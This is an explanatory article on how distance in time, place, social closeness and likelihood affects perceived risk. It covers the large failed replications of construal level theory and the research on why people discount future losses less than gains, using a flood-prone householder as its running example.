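# How distance in time, place and social closeness shapes perceived risk, and why people put off acting on known threats

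## What are perceived risk, distance and procrastination?

Perceived risk is how dangerous something seems to a person, including how likely and how bad the harm seems and how it feels to think about it. It often differs from the chance and size of harm that an engineer or an insurer would calculate, and psychologists have spent some fifty years trying to explain the difference. One popular explanation is that distance leads people to neglect threats that are far in the future, far away or likely to harm someone else, and that even those who accept that a threat is real put off acting on it. This explanation combines a claim about perception with a claim about action, and either could be true without the other.

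A householder who lives near a river knows from the flood map that her house can flood, but she has not bought a barrier for the front door. She may think a flood is very unlikely. She may think it is likely enough but care little about a loss that could be ten years away, or she may not think about flooding at all on a dry day. She may also have a good reason to wait.

### Measured risk and perceived risk

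Suppose river records show a 1 in 100 chance of a flood in any year, and a flood would do $40,000 of damage. The measured risk is the chance times the damage, or $400 a year on average. A $2,000 barrier that prevents three quarters of the damage would save $300 a year on average, so it would pay for itself in just under seven years, ignoring interest. The chance of at least one flood over thirty years is about 26%, even though 1 in 100 sounds remote.

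The measured figure is still an estimate from past records, and rivers change. Multiplying probability by loss also gives the same result for a 1-in-100 chance of losing $40,000 as for a 1-in-10 chance of losing $4,000, although the larger loss could ruin a household that would easily recover from the smaller one. Someone who fears the rarer, larger loss more is therefore not necessarily making a mistake.

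There are two main accounts of what goes into perceived risk. The older one comes from the psychologist Paul Slovic and his collaborators, who asked people to rate hazards on many qualities and then looked for ratings that rose and fell together. Slovic (1987), in *Perception of risk*, presented this work as an aid to officials, because well-meant policies may fail if officials do not understand how the public thinks about danger. Most of the ratings fall into two dimensions, dread and unfamiliarity. Dread covers a felt lack of control, the potential for catastrophe and the feeling of dread itself. Unfamiliarity covers whether the hazard seems new, unobservable, unknown to those exposed or slow to do its harm. In one early survey of 30 hazards, people rated nuclear power at or near the bad end of every scale, but judged X-rays, which also involve radiation, more familiar, less dreadful and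 less risky.

In this scheme, delayed harm makes a hazard more unfamiliar. Delay does not automatically make a danger seem small, since people who rated the harm from nuclear power as delayed still rated nuclear power as very risky. A river flood would probably score low on unfamiliarity, because everyone on the street knows what floodwater does. The ratings explain differences in public alarm between hazards better than differences in worry between neighbours.

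The second account concerns feelings at the moment of decision. In standard theories of choice, people estimate how likely and how bad each outcome is, combine the two and choose, and feelings are a by-product. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001), in *Risk as Feelings*, argued that feelings strongly influence the choice itself. They meant the fear or dread a person feels while thinking about the risk, not the regret she expects to feel later if things go wrong. This fear depends on how vividly she can picture the harm, whether she has lived through it and how soon it might come, but rather little on the odds. When fear and judgement conflict, on this account, people often act on the fear. *Risk Perception and Affect* (2006) calls the two responses "risk as feelings" and "risk as analysis", and calls reliance on the first the "affect heuristic".

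Some of the evidence comes from flood insurance, which is notoriously hard to sell even with heavy subsidies. Loewenstein and colleagues suggest that people don't picture a flood vividly enough to be frightened into buying it. Poor sales alone are weak evidence for this, because people who underestimate the chance of a flood would also be reluctant to buy. A 1970s survey by Howard Kunreuther and colleagues provides stronger evidence. People who had been through a flood or earthquake, or who knew someone who had, were much more likely to hold insurance, and the difference remained after the researchers allowed for how likely people thought another disaster was. The survey is still not conclusive, because a stated expectation is a rough measure of what someone believes, and people who know flood victims may differ in other ways, such as how many of their neighbours are insured.

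The two accounts overlap because dread is a feeling, but they differ on what a questionnaire can capture. For example, someone can rate floods as a serious hazard on every scale and still feel nothing when walking past the river.

### Four distances, and what they might change

Psychological distance is how far an event seems from the person here and now. It has four forms, and the householder can experience all of them.

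- Distance in time: a flood that she expects in twenty years, as against one this spring.
- Distance in space: a flood on a river at the other end of the country.
- Social distance: a flood that will ruin a stranger's house, or that of whoever buys hers, as against her sister's.
- Distance in likelihood: a flood that comes once in a thousand years, as against one that comes most winters.

Real threats tend to be distant in several ways at once. A flood from rising seas in 2090 is decades away, it may strike another coast, and most of its victims are not yet born. If people neglect it, that alone doesn't show which distance is responsible, so experimenters try to vary one and hold the others constant. This is difficult because many people who are told that a flood is twenty years off will also assume that it is less certain, or that somebody will have built a wall by then. Construal level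 theory, which holds that people picture distant things more abstractly, treats time, place, social closeness and likelihood as versions of the same kind of distance. However, they are not equally good reasons for caring less, because a lower chance of flooding directly lowers the measured risk, while a flood does the same damage whichever river it comes from.

Distance could affect the householder in three ways. It could change how likely she thinks the harm is. It could change how much the harm counts without changing that estimate, so that she agrees the house will probably flood within twenty years but gives a loss in year twenty very little weight against $2,000 today. Or it could change how much she feels or notices the threat, so that she does not think about the flood, even though she would judge its likelihood and weigh the loss sensibly if asked.

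People's emotional response to a risk can differ from what they know about its probability. In laboratory experiments that Loewenstein and colleagues review, volunteers waited through a countdown for a possible electric shock while researchers recorded their heart rate and sweating. Stronger shocks produced more arousal, but the stated probability of a shock made almost no difference unless it was zero.

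Yuval Rottenstreich and Christopher Hsee found something similar when they asked people how much they would pay to avoid a loss. People offered $1 to avoid a 1% chance of losing $20 and $18 to avoid a 99% chance. When the threat was a brief, painful shock, their offers rose only from $7 to $10, so the change in probability had much less effect when the outcome was frightening. Both sets of experiments used small harms a few minutes away, or imagined ones. They show that people's feelings about a threat can diverge from how likely they judge it to be, but not how far the two diverge for a threat such as a flood.

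The wording of a survey matters. "How likely is it?", "How much would you pay to prevent it?" and "How worried are you?" are different questions, so a study that finds distance lowers worry has not shown that it lowers judged likelihood. Worry also does not necessarily lead people to take precautions. In the 1960s, Howard Leventhal and Jean Watts showed visitors to a state fair films about smoking and lung cancer. The most frightening film reduced smoking the most but left viewers less willing to have a chest X-ray.

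### Procrastination and other reasons for doing nothing

Procrastination is putting off an intended action despite expecting to be worse off for the delay. The householder procrastinates if she means to order the barrier, could do it tonight, and thinks it foolish to wait any longer, but still does not order it. She is not procrastinating if she has decided that the barrier is not worth the money, because she does not intend to buy it, or if she wants one but cannot afford it, because the delay is not her choice.

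Three of her neighbours have no barrier either, but they are not procrastinating. One has never seen the flood map and does not know that his house is at risk. Another has seen it and thinks the council drew it wrongly. The third knows that the council will decide in March whether to build a flood wall, and is keeping her $2,000 until then. This is strategic waiting, which means postponing an action because what one will learn or save by waiting outweighs the downside of the delay. A leaflet about the flood risk might help the first neighbour, but it will do little for the procrastinator, who already knows about the risk.

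Strategic waiting is hard to tell apart from procrastination, because people who are putting something off can usually find a reason that sounds strategic. It helps to ask what the person is waiting for, when it will arrive and what she would do differently once it had. The neighbour who is waiting for March can answer these questions. "I want to see how things develop" may be an answer too, but it gives no point at which the waiting would end.

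The English proverb about not crossing a bridge till you come to it covers both cases. The American Heritage idioms dictionary, in its entry *cross a bridge when one comes to it*, describes the origin as lost and gives the earliest record as Henry Wadsworth Longfellow's verse drama *The Golden Legend*, of 1851. However, Longfellow had used the saying in 1850, and there is a use from 1849. In the drama, a peasant named Ursula has a daughter who has gone away to give her life for a sick prince's cure. When a forester brings news that the prince is well, Ursula concludes that her daughter is dead. The forester tells her not to cross the bridge till she comes to it, which he calls "a proverb old, and of excellent wit". The daughter turns out to be alive and will marry the prince.

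The advice is good there because Ursula can do nothing. Whatever happened to her daughter has already happened, so grieving early would only hurt her. But the householder's barrier has a lead time, the time between deciding to take a precaution and being protected by it. If the supplier needs three weeks, she cannot cross this bridge when she comes to it. *Crossing Bridges*, a 1928 New Zealand newspaper column, made a similar complaint about people who constantly repeat the proverb, warning that some of the bridges ahead may be rotten.

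People still disagree about whether "cross that bridge when you come to it" is good advice. Will asked a phrase forum what the saying meant in *Don't cross the bridge* (2005). One contributor called it questionable advice. Another defended it with that year's flooding of New Orleans in mind. This contributor thought officials there had held back for fear of what their actions might lead to, and would have done better if a colleague had given them that advice. Used this way, the proverb is a reason to act at once and deal with the side effects later.

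### How to read the studies

Much of the evidence on distance comes from experiments that compare two groups. Suppose one group of householders reads about a flood next spring, another reads about a flood in twenty years, and both rate their worry from 0 to 10. The averages are 5.4 and 5.0, and individual answers typically lie about 2 points from the average. The standardised effect size, d, is the difference between the averages divided by that spread, here 0.4 divided by 2, or 0.2. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. With a d of 0.2, a person picked at random from the more worried group will be more worried than one picked from the other group about 56 times in 100, where 50 would mean no difference. With a d of 0.5, this rises to about 64 times in 100. A d for worry does not measure how many people went on to buy a flood barrier.

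In a preregistered study, the researchers record their prediction, sample size and method of analysis before they see the data, which makes it much harder to try several analyses and report only the one that worked. A meta-analysis pools many studies of the same question into one average, usually giving larger studies more weight. Journals have tended to publish positive results, so studies that found nothing often go unpublished and the pooled effect comes out too large. A single large preregistered study that finds no effect can therefore be better evidence than a meta-analysis of dozens of small studies that finds a medium-sized effect.

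## Do people picture distant threats more abstractly?

Construal level theory proposes that people picture distant things more abstractly. The psychologists Nira Liberman and Yaacov Trope introduced it in 1998 for distance in time, and they and others later extended it to space, social closeness and likelihood. It is the best-known attempt to explain the effects of all four kinds of distance together. Most of the hundreds of published experiments on the theory support it, but much larger recent tests suggest that distance in time has a very small effect on abstraction and that the other three kinds may have none.

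### From distance to choice

Construal level is how abstractly a person pictures something. A low-level picture is concrete and detailed, while a high-level one keeps only the gist. *The Effects of Psychological Distance on Abstraction* (Soderberg, Callahan and colleagues, 2015) uses the example of a slice of pie, which someone can think of as a homemade blueberry pie with a lattice crust or just as a dessert.

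The theory links distance to choice in three steps. The first is that distance raises the construal level, which means people picture distant things more abstractly. The theory predicts that if the householder expects the river to flood next week, she will picture the gap under her front door, the car parked in the street and the sofa she can't lift alone. If she expects the flood in twenty years, she will picture something more like "our home gets flooded". The theory's reasoning is that a gist stays useful over a greater distance. "Play a CD" only works where there are CDs, but "play some music" works almost anywhere. Similarly, the householder may have a different door, car and sofa in twenty years, but she will still want to keep the water out.

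Picturing a threat more abstractly shifts a person's attention from how to do something to why. She thinks about filling sandbags when a flood is expected next week, but about keeping her family safe when it is further off.

Finally, the shift in attention changes what people decide. Liberman and Trope treated an option's desirability as part of why someone would choose it and its feasibility as part of how they would do it, so desirability should count for more in distant decisions. In a 2007 experiment that Soderberg and colleagues describe, volunteers said how willing they would be to sign up for promotional campaigns. When a campaign was unlikely to go ahead, they were keener on the desirable ones and less keen on the convenient ones. On this account, someone who agrees to fit a flood barrier next year would be thinking mostly about the protection. When next year comes, she would be thinking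 about the drilling and the bill, and might back out even though she had sincerely meant to do it.

The theory predicts that a distant flood will seem less dangerous only if we also assume that abstract pictures of a threat are less frightening than concrete ones. This is plausible, since fear seems to depend on how vividly people can imagine a harm, but it could be wrong. "We could lose our home" is more abstract than "the carpet will get wet", and it is also more alarming. The experiments described below test whether distance makes people think more abstractly, not whether it makes them less afraid.

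### The case for the theory

The most common measure of abstraction is the Behavior Identification Form, a questionnaire published by Robin Vallacher and Daniel Wegner in 1989. It gives two descriptions for each of 25 everyday activities. "Locking a door", for example, can be "putting a key in the lock" or "securing the house". The first describes how the action is done, and the second, more abstract description gives the reason for it. A person's score is the number of abstract descriptions they pick. Most of the activities are harmless, such as reading, painting a room and brushing teeth. The closest thing to a threat is having a cavity filled, so applying the results to floods depends on the theory holding, as proposed, for objects and events of every kind.

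In their 1998 study, Liberman and Trope gave 19 of these activities to 32 people. Some imagined doing them tomorrow and the rest next year. The next-year group chose more abstract descriptions, with a d of 0.92, a very large effect for a change of one phrase. In 2006 Kentaro Fujita and colleagues asked 68 students in New York to imagine that they had moved into a new apartment, either just under 3 miles away or more than 3,000 miles away near Los Angeles. The students who imagined the distant apartment gave more abstract answers, with a d of 0.55.

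A 2015 meta-analysis by Soderberg and colleagues pooled 125 studies that had measured abstraction directly. Distance had an average effect of 0.475 on abstraction, on a scale nearly identical to d, and the effect was about the same for all four kinds of distance. Researchers who had not worked with Trope or Liberman found effects as large as those who had, and the effects had not shrunk over the years. The team also pooled studies of whether distance went on to change people's evaluations, predictions or behaviour, and again found a medium-sized effect.

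However, most of the studies were small, and a small study can only reach statistical significance by finding a large effect. A difference is significant if chance alone would produce one that big less than 5% of the time. With 16 people in each group, that requires a d of about 0.72, and with 34 in each group, about 0.48. If the true effect is 0.1, most small studies will miss it, and the few that reach significance will overstate it several times over. Journals are also most likely to publish those few.

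Soderberg and colleagues checked for missing unfavourable studies with a method that estimates how many there are and fills them in. This added 39 studies and lowered the average effect to 0.30. They still preferred the higher, unadjusted figure, partly because crude questionnaires make effects look smaller than they are. They expected this error to partly offset the one from missing studies, but could not tell whether the two were of similar size.

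Other researchers were more sceptical. In a 2022 post on the blog Replication Index, *Construal Level Theory is Bullshit*, the psychologist Ulrich Schimmack analysed 3,970 test results from 200 articles. From the strength of the results, he estimated that only about 14% of all the tests researchers had run would have been significant, far below the share they reported. His analysis was rough because it included tests unrelated to the theory. He also predicted that a large replication then being planned would find an effect size below 0.2.

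In a 2024 preprint, Maximilian Maier and colleagues reanalysed the data that Soderberg's team had collected, using newer methods that compare several possible forms of publication bias. Their corrected estimate of the direct effect of distance on abstraction was close to zero, according to *Effects of Psychological Distance on Mental Abstraction* (Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues, 2026). A different correction had left an effect of 0.30 from the same experiments. Both corrections depend on assumptions about unpublished studies, but new data can test the effect without those assumptions.

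### The 2026 replication

Calderon and colleagues collected data from 11,775 people at 78 laboratories in 27 countries and regions. Their study was a registered report, meaning the journal reviewed the plan before anyone collected data. Each participant took part in one of four experiments, all of which used the Behavior Identification Form.

The experiments on time and space closely copied those of 1998 and 2006. The team found no suitable originals for social distance and likelihood, so they adapted the same design. For social distance, participants imagined someone else doing the activities. A 24-year-old British woman might read about Hannah, a 26-year-old who had a lot in common with her, or Paul, a 44-year-old who had little in common with her. For likelihood, participants imagined helping a friend move house. The friend would move only if he got a new job, and his chance of getting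 it was either 95% or 5%.

The table gives effect sizes as d. Positive values mean that distance made people think more abstractly. The brackets contain 95% confidence intervals, which are roughly the effect sizes that fit the data.

| Distance | Near and far versions | Original study | 2026 replication | After allowing for pleasantness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Tomorrow or next year | 0.92 | 0.08 (0.003 to 0.16) | 0.12 (0.06 to 0.19) |
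| Space | A home near one's own city or near a distant one | 0.55 | 0.04 (−0.03 to 0.11) | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.06) |
| Social closeness | A similar or a dissimilar person | None | −0.27 (−0.34 to −0.19) | 0.006 (−0.05 to 0.07) |
| Likelihood | A 95% or a 5% chance | None | 0.03 (−0.05 to 0.11) | 0.03 (−0.02 to 0.07) |

The effect of time was in the predicted direction but less than a tenth of its original size (d = 0.08, compared with 0.92). People who imagined next year chose an average of 9.41 abstract descriptions out of 19, and people who imagined tomorrow chose 9.09. A random person from the next-year group would score higher than one from the tomorrow group about 52 times in 100, compared with about 74 for the original effect and 50 if there were no effect.

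Social distance had the opposite effect to the one predicted, because of a flaw in the questionnaire. Participants tended to pick flattering descriptions for people like themselves, and those were usually the abstract ones. "Securing the house", for example, is more abstract than "putting a key in the lock", but it also sounds nicer. Once the researchers controlled for pleasantness, the effect of social distance disappeared. A reviewer had raised this problem at the planning stage, and a separate group asked to compare the descriptions did rate the abstract ones as more positive (d = 0.75), but the researchers had concluded from an earlier experiment's data that the problem would do little harm.

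The same adjustment raised the estimate for time to 0.12, because the effect was stronger where the two descriptions were equally pleasant. Distance in time therefore probably makes people think slightly more abstractly, but the effect is less consistent than the theory would suggest. In the unadjusted data, Calderon and colleagues found a clear effect in the predicted direction for five of the 19 activities and in the opposite direction for another five.

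Earlier, smaller replications had similar results. Calderon, Mac Giolla and colleagues (2020) tried twice to reproduce the effect of an event's likelihood on how abstractly people think about it, and found no effect either time. Their experiments had 115 and 120 participants, compared with 20 and 34 in the originals.

McCarthy (2018), in *An Investigation of Abstract Construal on Impression Formation*, repeated his own earlier study at eight sites to test one of the later steps in the theory. Participants read a list of a person's traits that included either "warm" or "cold", and were told that the person was a student at their university now or had been one ten years ago. If people judge distant individuals by an overall impression, the word should sway them more when the student is from the past. The effect was 0.41 in the original study and 0.10 in the repeat, which had 1,069 participants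 and an interval from −0.01 to 0.22. McCarthy thought the true effect was probably positive but small. He also admitted that he could not remember whether he had looked at the results to decide when to stop collecting the original data, a practice that inflates effects.

The broadest test so far is *Empirical Audit of Construal Level Theory* (2025), a talk at the Budapest meeting of the Society for the Improvement of Psychological Science. The researchers repeated 20 randomly selected published studies of the theory, each with 2.5 times as many people as the original, 6,513 in all. Nineteen failed to replicate. The average effect was a correlation of less than 0.10 (a d of about 0.2).

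The replications averaged about 326 people each. In a simple comparison of two groups, a study of that size would detect a true effect of d = 0.2 a little under half the time. If all twenty effects were real and had a d of 0.2, about nine replications should have succeeded, but only one did. This calculation is rough because some of the designs may have been more complicated, and the results come from a conference talk, which deserves less weight than a reviewed paper. But the replicated studies were sampled from the literature at large, so a poor choice of studies can't easily explain the result.

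### Could flaws in the replication explain the results?

*The Effect of Psychological Distance on Level of Construal*, a commentary published in the same journal as the 2026 replication, defends the theory and criticises the replication. According to the commentary, many participants were inattentive, some were not native speakers of the language they were tested in, and some translations did not preserve the original meaning. It also describes the manipulations of distance as confusing, weak or mixed up with pleasantness, and objects that the checks on them did not test the wording participants had seen.

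Inattention was a problem. In the experiment on time, 632 of 2,941 people gave the wrong answer when asked when the activities would happen. But when Calderon and colleagues excluded these people, the effect was still 0.08, although the interval now just included zero. Inattention would also have to be extreme to explain the whole difference. If people who ignore the instruction show no effect and everyone else shows the original 0.92, more than nine in ten would have to ignore it to bring the average down to 0.08. Starting from the meta-analysis's lower estimate of 0.30, nearly three in four would.

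Calderon and colleagues found no sign that the effect varied with country or language, as it should have if translation were the main problem. The laboratories' results differed no more than chance would produce. This evidence is good but not decisive, because with only about 37 people per laboratory in each experiment, the study could have missed a moderate difference between good and poor translations.

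Another complaint is that the manipulations were weak. The researchers checked them by having each participant rate the wording from an experiment they had not taken part in. People said that "next year" felt more distant than "tomorrow" (d = 0.98), but they were rating the phrase in general. Brushing one's teeth next year may not feel very different from brushing them tomorrow. However, the 1998 study found an effect of 0.92 with the same activities and almost the same wording, so a weak manipulation cannot explain why the effect shrank. It could still mean that neither study was a good test of how people think about larger events, such as a flood or a house move.

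The Behavior Identification Form, too, covers only part of construal level theory. It measures whether people think about how an action is done or why, but the theory is also about things like broad and narrow categories. The replication team chose the form because it can detect a change in abstraction and the other four questionnaires they tried on a computer did not work as intended. When they told people directly to think about events more abstractly or more concretely, scores on the form differed with a d of 1.42. Calderon and colleagues also mention work from 2023 suggesting that a revised version gives larger and more reliable effects of time.

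The defenders' commentary also includes a reanalysis of part of the 2026 data and a new replication, both of which show an effect of time on abstraction, and it cites recent preregistered studies with larger samples. None of this evidence conflicts with the adjusted estimate of 0.12. The defenders' objections may well explain why the replication somewhat underestimated the effect of time, but they don't explain a fall from 0.92 to 0.08. The new analyses also cover only time, so they don't show whether space, social closeness or likelihood affects abstraction.

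Another commentary in the journal, *Rethinking the Evaluation of Psychological Theories*, argues that researchers should revise theories as evidence accumulates instead of declaring them successes or failures. This is sensible, but a revised theory would have to specify when distance makes people think more abstractly, and by how much. A theory limited to small effects of distance in time would be much less useful for explaining why people neglect threats.

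### What depends on the theory

If construal level theory is wrong, researchers would lose one explanation of how distance changes people's judgements, which is that it makes their thoughts more abstract. They would also lose the main reason for treating the four distances as interchangeable. This matters for research that drew on the theory, including some attempts to make climate change feel closer and an experiment on timelines for artificial intelligence, although the results may have other explanations.

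Calderon and colleagues ask how such small effects on abstraction could produce the much larger effects on judgement and behaviour that earlier studies reported. Some of those larger effects are probably exaggerated too, as McCarthy's turned out to be. Others may be real but have a different cause. A householder who agrees to fit a barrier next year and then backs out may do so simply because the cost is now immediate and the benefit is still far off.

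The other explanations for neglecting a threat don't require people to picture it more abstractly. Researchers measure temporal discounting by asking people to choose between sooner and later outcomes, and optimism bias by asking them to compare their own risk with other people's. Someone can also avoid thinking about a flood because it is unpleasant, however concretely she pictures it. The failure of construal level theory therefore doesn't count against these explanations, though each needs its own evidence.

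## How much less does a harm count because it comes later?

Temporal discounting, which means giving an outcome less weight the later it comes, is perhaps the most familiar explanation for why people neglect distant threats. Most of the research on it concerns money that people might receive. People discount losses much less, and a large minority would rather take a loss now than wait for it.

### Exponential and hyperbolic discounting

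Suppose the householder knows for certain that a flood in ten years will do $1,000 of damage to her garage, and that a $500 pump, bought today, would prevent it. Under exponential discounting, the damage has a present weight of

A/(1 + r)^t

where A is the size of the loss, r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years until the loss. At a rate of 5% a year, the damage weighs 1,000/1.05^10, or about $614. That is more than $500, so the pump is worth buying. Discounting money at this rate need not be neglect. If she put $614 into an account that paid 5% a year, she would have $1,000 when the flood came.

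Under hyperbolic discounting, the present weight is

A/(1 + kt)

where A and t have the same meaning and k sets how steeply the weight falls. If k is zero, timing makes no difference. With k at 0.25, the damage weighs 1,000/3.5, or about $286, and the pump is not worth buying.

The two answers differ mainly because the second person discounts more steeply, since an exponential rate of 13.3% would also give $286. The two forms differ in how they spread the discounting over the years. An exponential discounter takes off the same percentage every year, while a hyperbolic discounter with a k of 0.25 takes off 20% in the first year, about 7% in the tenth, and less each year after that. Over a century, the hyperbolic discounter therefore gives the loss more weight than the exponential discounter does.

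| Years until a $1,000 loss | Exponential, r = 5% | Hyperbolic, k = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | $952 | $800 |
| 10 | $614 | $286 |
| 50 | $87 | $74 |
| 100 | $8 | $38 |

Hardisty (2011), in *Temporal Discounting of Losses*, describes the exponential form as the standard for rational choice, but notes that the hyperbolic form typically fits people's actual choices better. One reason to prefer the exponential form as a standard is that, unlike the hyperbolic form, it never leads people to change their minds just because time has passed.

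Suppose the flood will come in twenty years and the householder can wait ten years to buy the pump. With k at 0.25, the $500 cost now weighs $143 and the $1,000 of damage weighs $167, so she plans to buy it. Ten years later, the dollar amounts are the same, but the cost weighs the full $500 and the damage only $286, so she backs out. Her preference flips when the purchase is six years away and the cost and the damage both weigh $200. If she discounted exponentially at 5%, the damage would always weigh about 1.2 times as much as the cost, and she would keep to her plan.

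This is a preference reversal, and it doesn't depend on how abstractly she pictures the flood. Researchers have often found such reversals with gains, where people who would wait for the larger of two distant payments switch to the smaller, earlier one as it gets close. The switch doesn't prove hyperbolic discounting, because people also tend to discount small sums more steeply than large ones, which could produce the same result.

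In 2008, psychologists reported the first such reversals with losses. Their participants preferred a smaller, sooner loss to a larger, later one when both were far off, but switched to the larger, later loss when both were near. They did not discount small losses more steeply than large ones, so the rival explanation doesn't work here. The result is therefore good evidence for the hyperbolic form. However, some people would rather get a loss over with, and the questions gave participants no way to show this, so the result applies only to people who want to put losses off.

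### Choices in 61 countries

Ruggeri, Panin and colleagues (2022), in *The globalizability of temporal discounting*, analysed answers from 13,629 people in 61 countries, with sums adjusted to local incomes. Americans first chose between $500 immediately and $550 in a year. For those who took the $500, the later payment rose to $600 and, if they still refused to wait, to $750. For those willing to wait, it fell to $510 and then $505. Participants also made these choices about money they would have to pay, and about receiving sums ten times as large.

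The team then used each person's answers to set up further choices and look for five inconsistencies, or "anomalies". The most common was discounting gains more than losses, which 40.1% of participants did. For example, someone might rather receive $500 now than $550 in a year, but also rather pay $500 now than $550 in a year. Far fewer participants (13.8%) were impatient for a small sum but willing to wait for a large one that grew by the same proportion. About 10.7% discounted more over two separate years than over a single two-year period. The other two anomalies had rates between 13.8% and 40.1%. In one, people's preferences changed depending on whether the same gain was described as a reward for waiting or as a price for getting the money early. The other was the preference reversal described above, in which someone takes $500 now over $550 in a year, but would choose $550 in two years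 over $500 in one.

All the anomalies appeared in every country, and 54% of participants showed at least one. But no single anomaly appeared in most participants, so a theory that everyone reverses their preferences as a date nears would be wrong about most people.

The researchers also scored each person's overall discounting from 0 to 19. National averages ranged from 7.1 in Japan to 14.1 in Argentina, but differences between countries never explained more than 20% of the variation. People in more unequal countries tended to discount more, but a person's income, compared with the local median, did not predict their score. People with more assets discounted less, except among the very wealthy. People with more debt also discounted less, mainly at low to medium levels of debt, perhaps because borrowing requires reasonably secure finances.

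These are correlations, so they don't show that inequality makes people impatient. Where inflation was very high, people discounted money they would receive much more steeply, but not money they would pay. Taking money sooner is sensible when prices are rising fast, because a fixed sum will buy much less in a year. People who do so may still care a great deal about the future.

The survey's choices were hypothetical, its sample leaned towards younger and better-educated internet users, and the team excluded almost half of the original 25,877 respondents, mostly for not finishing, rushing or failing an attention check. The survey is still strong evidence that discounting is not limited to students in rich countries. It is much weaker evidence about threats, because the questions were about money over one or two years, and the most common anomaly was that people treated losses differently from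 gains.

### Why people discount losses less

People discount future losses less than future gains. A year's delay makes a prize seem less valuable, but it reduces the weight of a fine by a smaller proportion. If people simply cared less about whatever comes later, they would put off every loss they could. The economist Richard Thaler reported this difference between losses and gains, called the sign effect, in 1981.

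Hardisty and Weber, in *Discounting Future Green* (2009), tested whether the sign effect extends beyond money. In their first study, 65 people imagined winning $250 in a lottery and, separately, having to pay a parking fine. Their average discount rate (k) was 0.35 for the win and 0.06 for the fine. The article reports an effect size (d) of 4.6 for this difference, but its averages and spreads imply about 1.1, which is still a large effect.

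The second study involved 118 people from the ten American postal areas with the worst air quality. They chose between an immediate change in money, air pollution or illness and one starting in a year. The table shows the later outcomes they treated, on average, as equal to the immediate one. The last column gives the percentage who did not discount the loss or who preferred to have it sooner.

| Change starting now | Equally good gain in a year | Equally bad loss in a year | Did not discount the loss |
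|---|---|---|---|
| $250 | $395 | $267.50 | 29% |
| 40 points on an air-quality index | 58 points | 45.2 points | 25% |
| 12 weeks of better or worse health | 21.2 weeks | 11.9 weeks | 43% |

By contrast, at least 90% of participants discounted each of the gains. Participants wanted a lot of compensation to wait for better health, but on average hardly cared whether an illness came now or next year.

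This difference could determine whether the householder buys the pump. If she discounted the flood as steeply as people in the first study discounted a lottery win, $1,000 of damage in ten years would count as $222 today, and she wouldn't pay $500 to prevent it. If she discounted it as they discounted the fine, it would count as $625, and she would pay. This calculation extends a one-year result to ten years, which may not be right, but it shows how misleading people's impatience for prizes could be as a guide to their response to threats.

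People who are impatient for gains may not be more likely to neglect future losses. In Hardisty and Weber's three studies, the correlations between how steeply people discounted monetary gains and monetary losses were −0.20, 0.05 and 0.08, none clearly different from zero.

The leading explanation for the sign effect is anticipatory dread, the unpleasantness of waiting for a harm. Suppose someone discounts a $100 fine due in a year to $80, but having it on her mind all year would be as bad as losing another $30. The later fine is then as bad as losing $110 today, so she would rather pay $100 now. George Loewenstein set out this idea in *Anticipation and the Valuation of Delayed Consumption* (1987). He asked 30 undergraduates how much they would pay to avoid an electric shock after various delays, and on average they offered more to avoid a future shock than an immediate one. That survey was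 small and the shocks were imagined, but in a 2006 experiment by Gregory Berns and colleagues that used real shocks, some volunteers chose a stronger shock straight away over waiting for a weaker one.

Loewenstein also described savouring, the pleasure of looking forward to something good. Dread can explain the sign effect only if it is stronger than savouring, because otherwise people would be as keen to delay treats as to hurry unpleasant events. Johnson and Dawson (2021), in *Dread Aversion and Economic Preferences*, found in economic survey data that people's displeasure at expecting a loss outweighed their pleasure at expecting an equal gain. The later published version, *Asymmetric anticipatory emotions and economic preferences* (2026), reports the same imbalance. Johnson and Dawson also found that people more prone to dread were more impatient, and suggest that these people want to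 spend less time thinking about risks. If so, some apparent impatience comes from minding future harm too much.

*Impatience and Savoring vs. Dread* (2020), also by Hardisty and Weber, reports that people wanted to have good things immediately more than they wanted to delay bad ones, across three main studies and twelve supplementary ones. Someone waiting for a treat has mixed feelings, because she enjoys imagining it but dislikes the wait, while someone waiting for a bill dislikes both imagining it and waiting.

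Past events offer another way to test the role of dread, because a painful event that is over can leave bad memories but can no longer be dreaded. If losses held their weight simply because they matter more than gains, they should do so in both the past and the future. In a conference poster, *The sign effect in past and future discounting*, Molouki, Hardisty and Caruso compared a one-hour massage with a one-minute electric shock, each in the past or the future. They found the sign effect for future events but not for past ones, and a similar result with small sums of money. In another study, people tasted jelly beans with flavours such as watermelon or earthworm, so the experience was real, though people liked the pleasant flavours more than they disliked the nasty ones.

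The published article, *The Sign Effect in Past and Future Discounting* (2019), reports six studies with 1,077 participants and makes the slightly weaker claim that the sign effect is stronger for future events than for past ones. It links the difference to how people felt while anticipating or remembering the event, and rules out several other explanations, including uncertainty and a general tendency for losses to matter more than gains. These findings support the dread account, although self-reported feelings can't establish that the feelings caused people's choices.

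A 2022 experiment tried to change people's feelings about waiting. Students imagined having a tooth pulled without anaesthetic in five days. They copied out two descriptions of the wait, one full of dread and the other more cheerful, in different orders. Those who copied the dread-filled description first expected the wait to be more unpleasant (d = 0.66). They were also more inclined to have other bad events happen now instead of in a week, with a clear difference for three of five events (d = 0.37 to 0.51). The results fit the theory, but students who had just copied out how awful it is to wait may have guessed what the researchers expected.

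### People who would rather have the loss now

Most experiments on losses ask people to choose between a smaller loss now and a larger one later. Someone who wants to get losses over with will pick the smaller, sooner loss, but so will someone who discounts later losses only slightly. To tell these two people apart, researchers have to offer losses of the same size, or let people choose a larger loss that comes sooner. Preferring the sooner loss then is called negative discounting.

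In the same 2022 research on dread, 329 college students said when they would like to gain or lose a fixed sum, either now or after a delay of between three days and a year. They chose to lose the money now in 41% of choices about losses, but to gain it later in only 4.9% of choices about gains. In a second experiment, about 60% or more of students wanted to have a hornet sting, a public embarrassment, expulsion from a club or a poor competition result now, whether the alternative was a week or a year away. They were more evenly divided over losing ¥100.

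In five studies of unpleasant experiences, most participants preferred to postpone losses of money and property. They disagreed much more about pain, embarrassment and rejection. Many chose to face these immediately, while some put them off for as long as possible.

This disagreement can make averages misleading. Suppose one person thinks losing $100 next year is as bad as losing $80 today, and another thinks it is as bad as losing $120 today. The average is $100, so as a group they appear not to care about timing, although both do.

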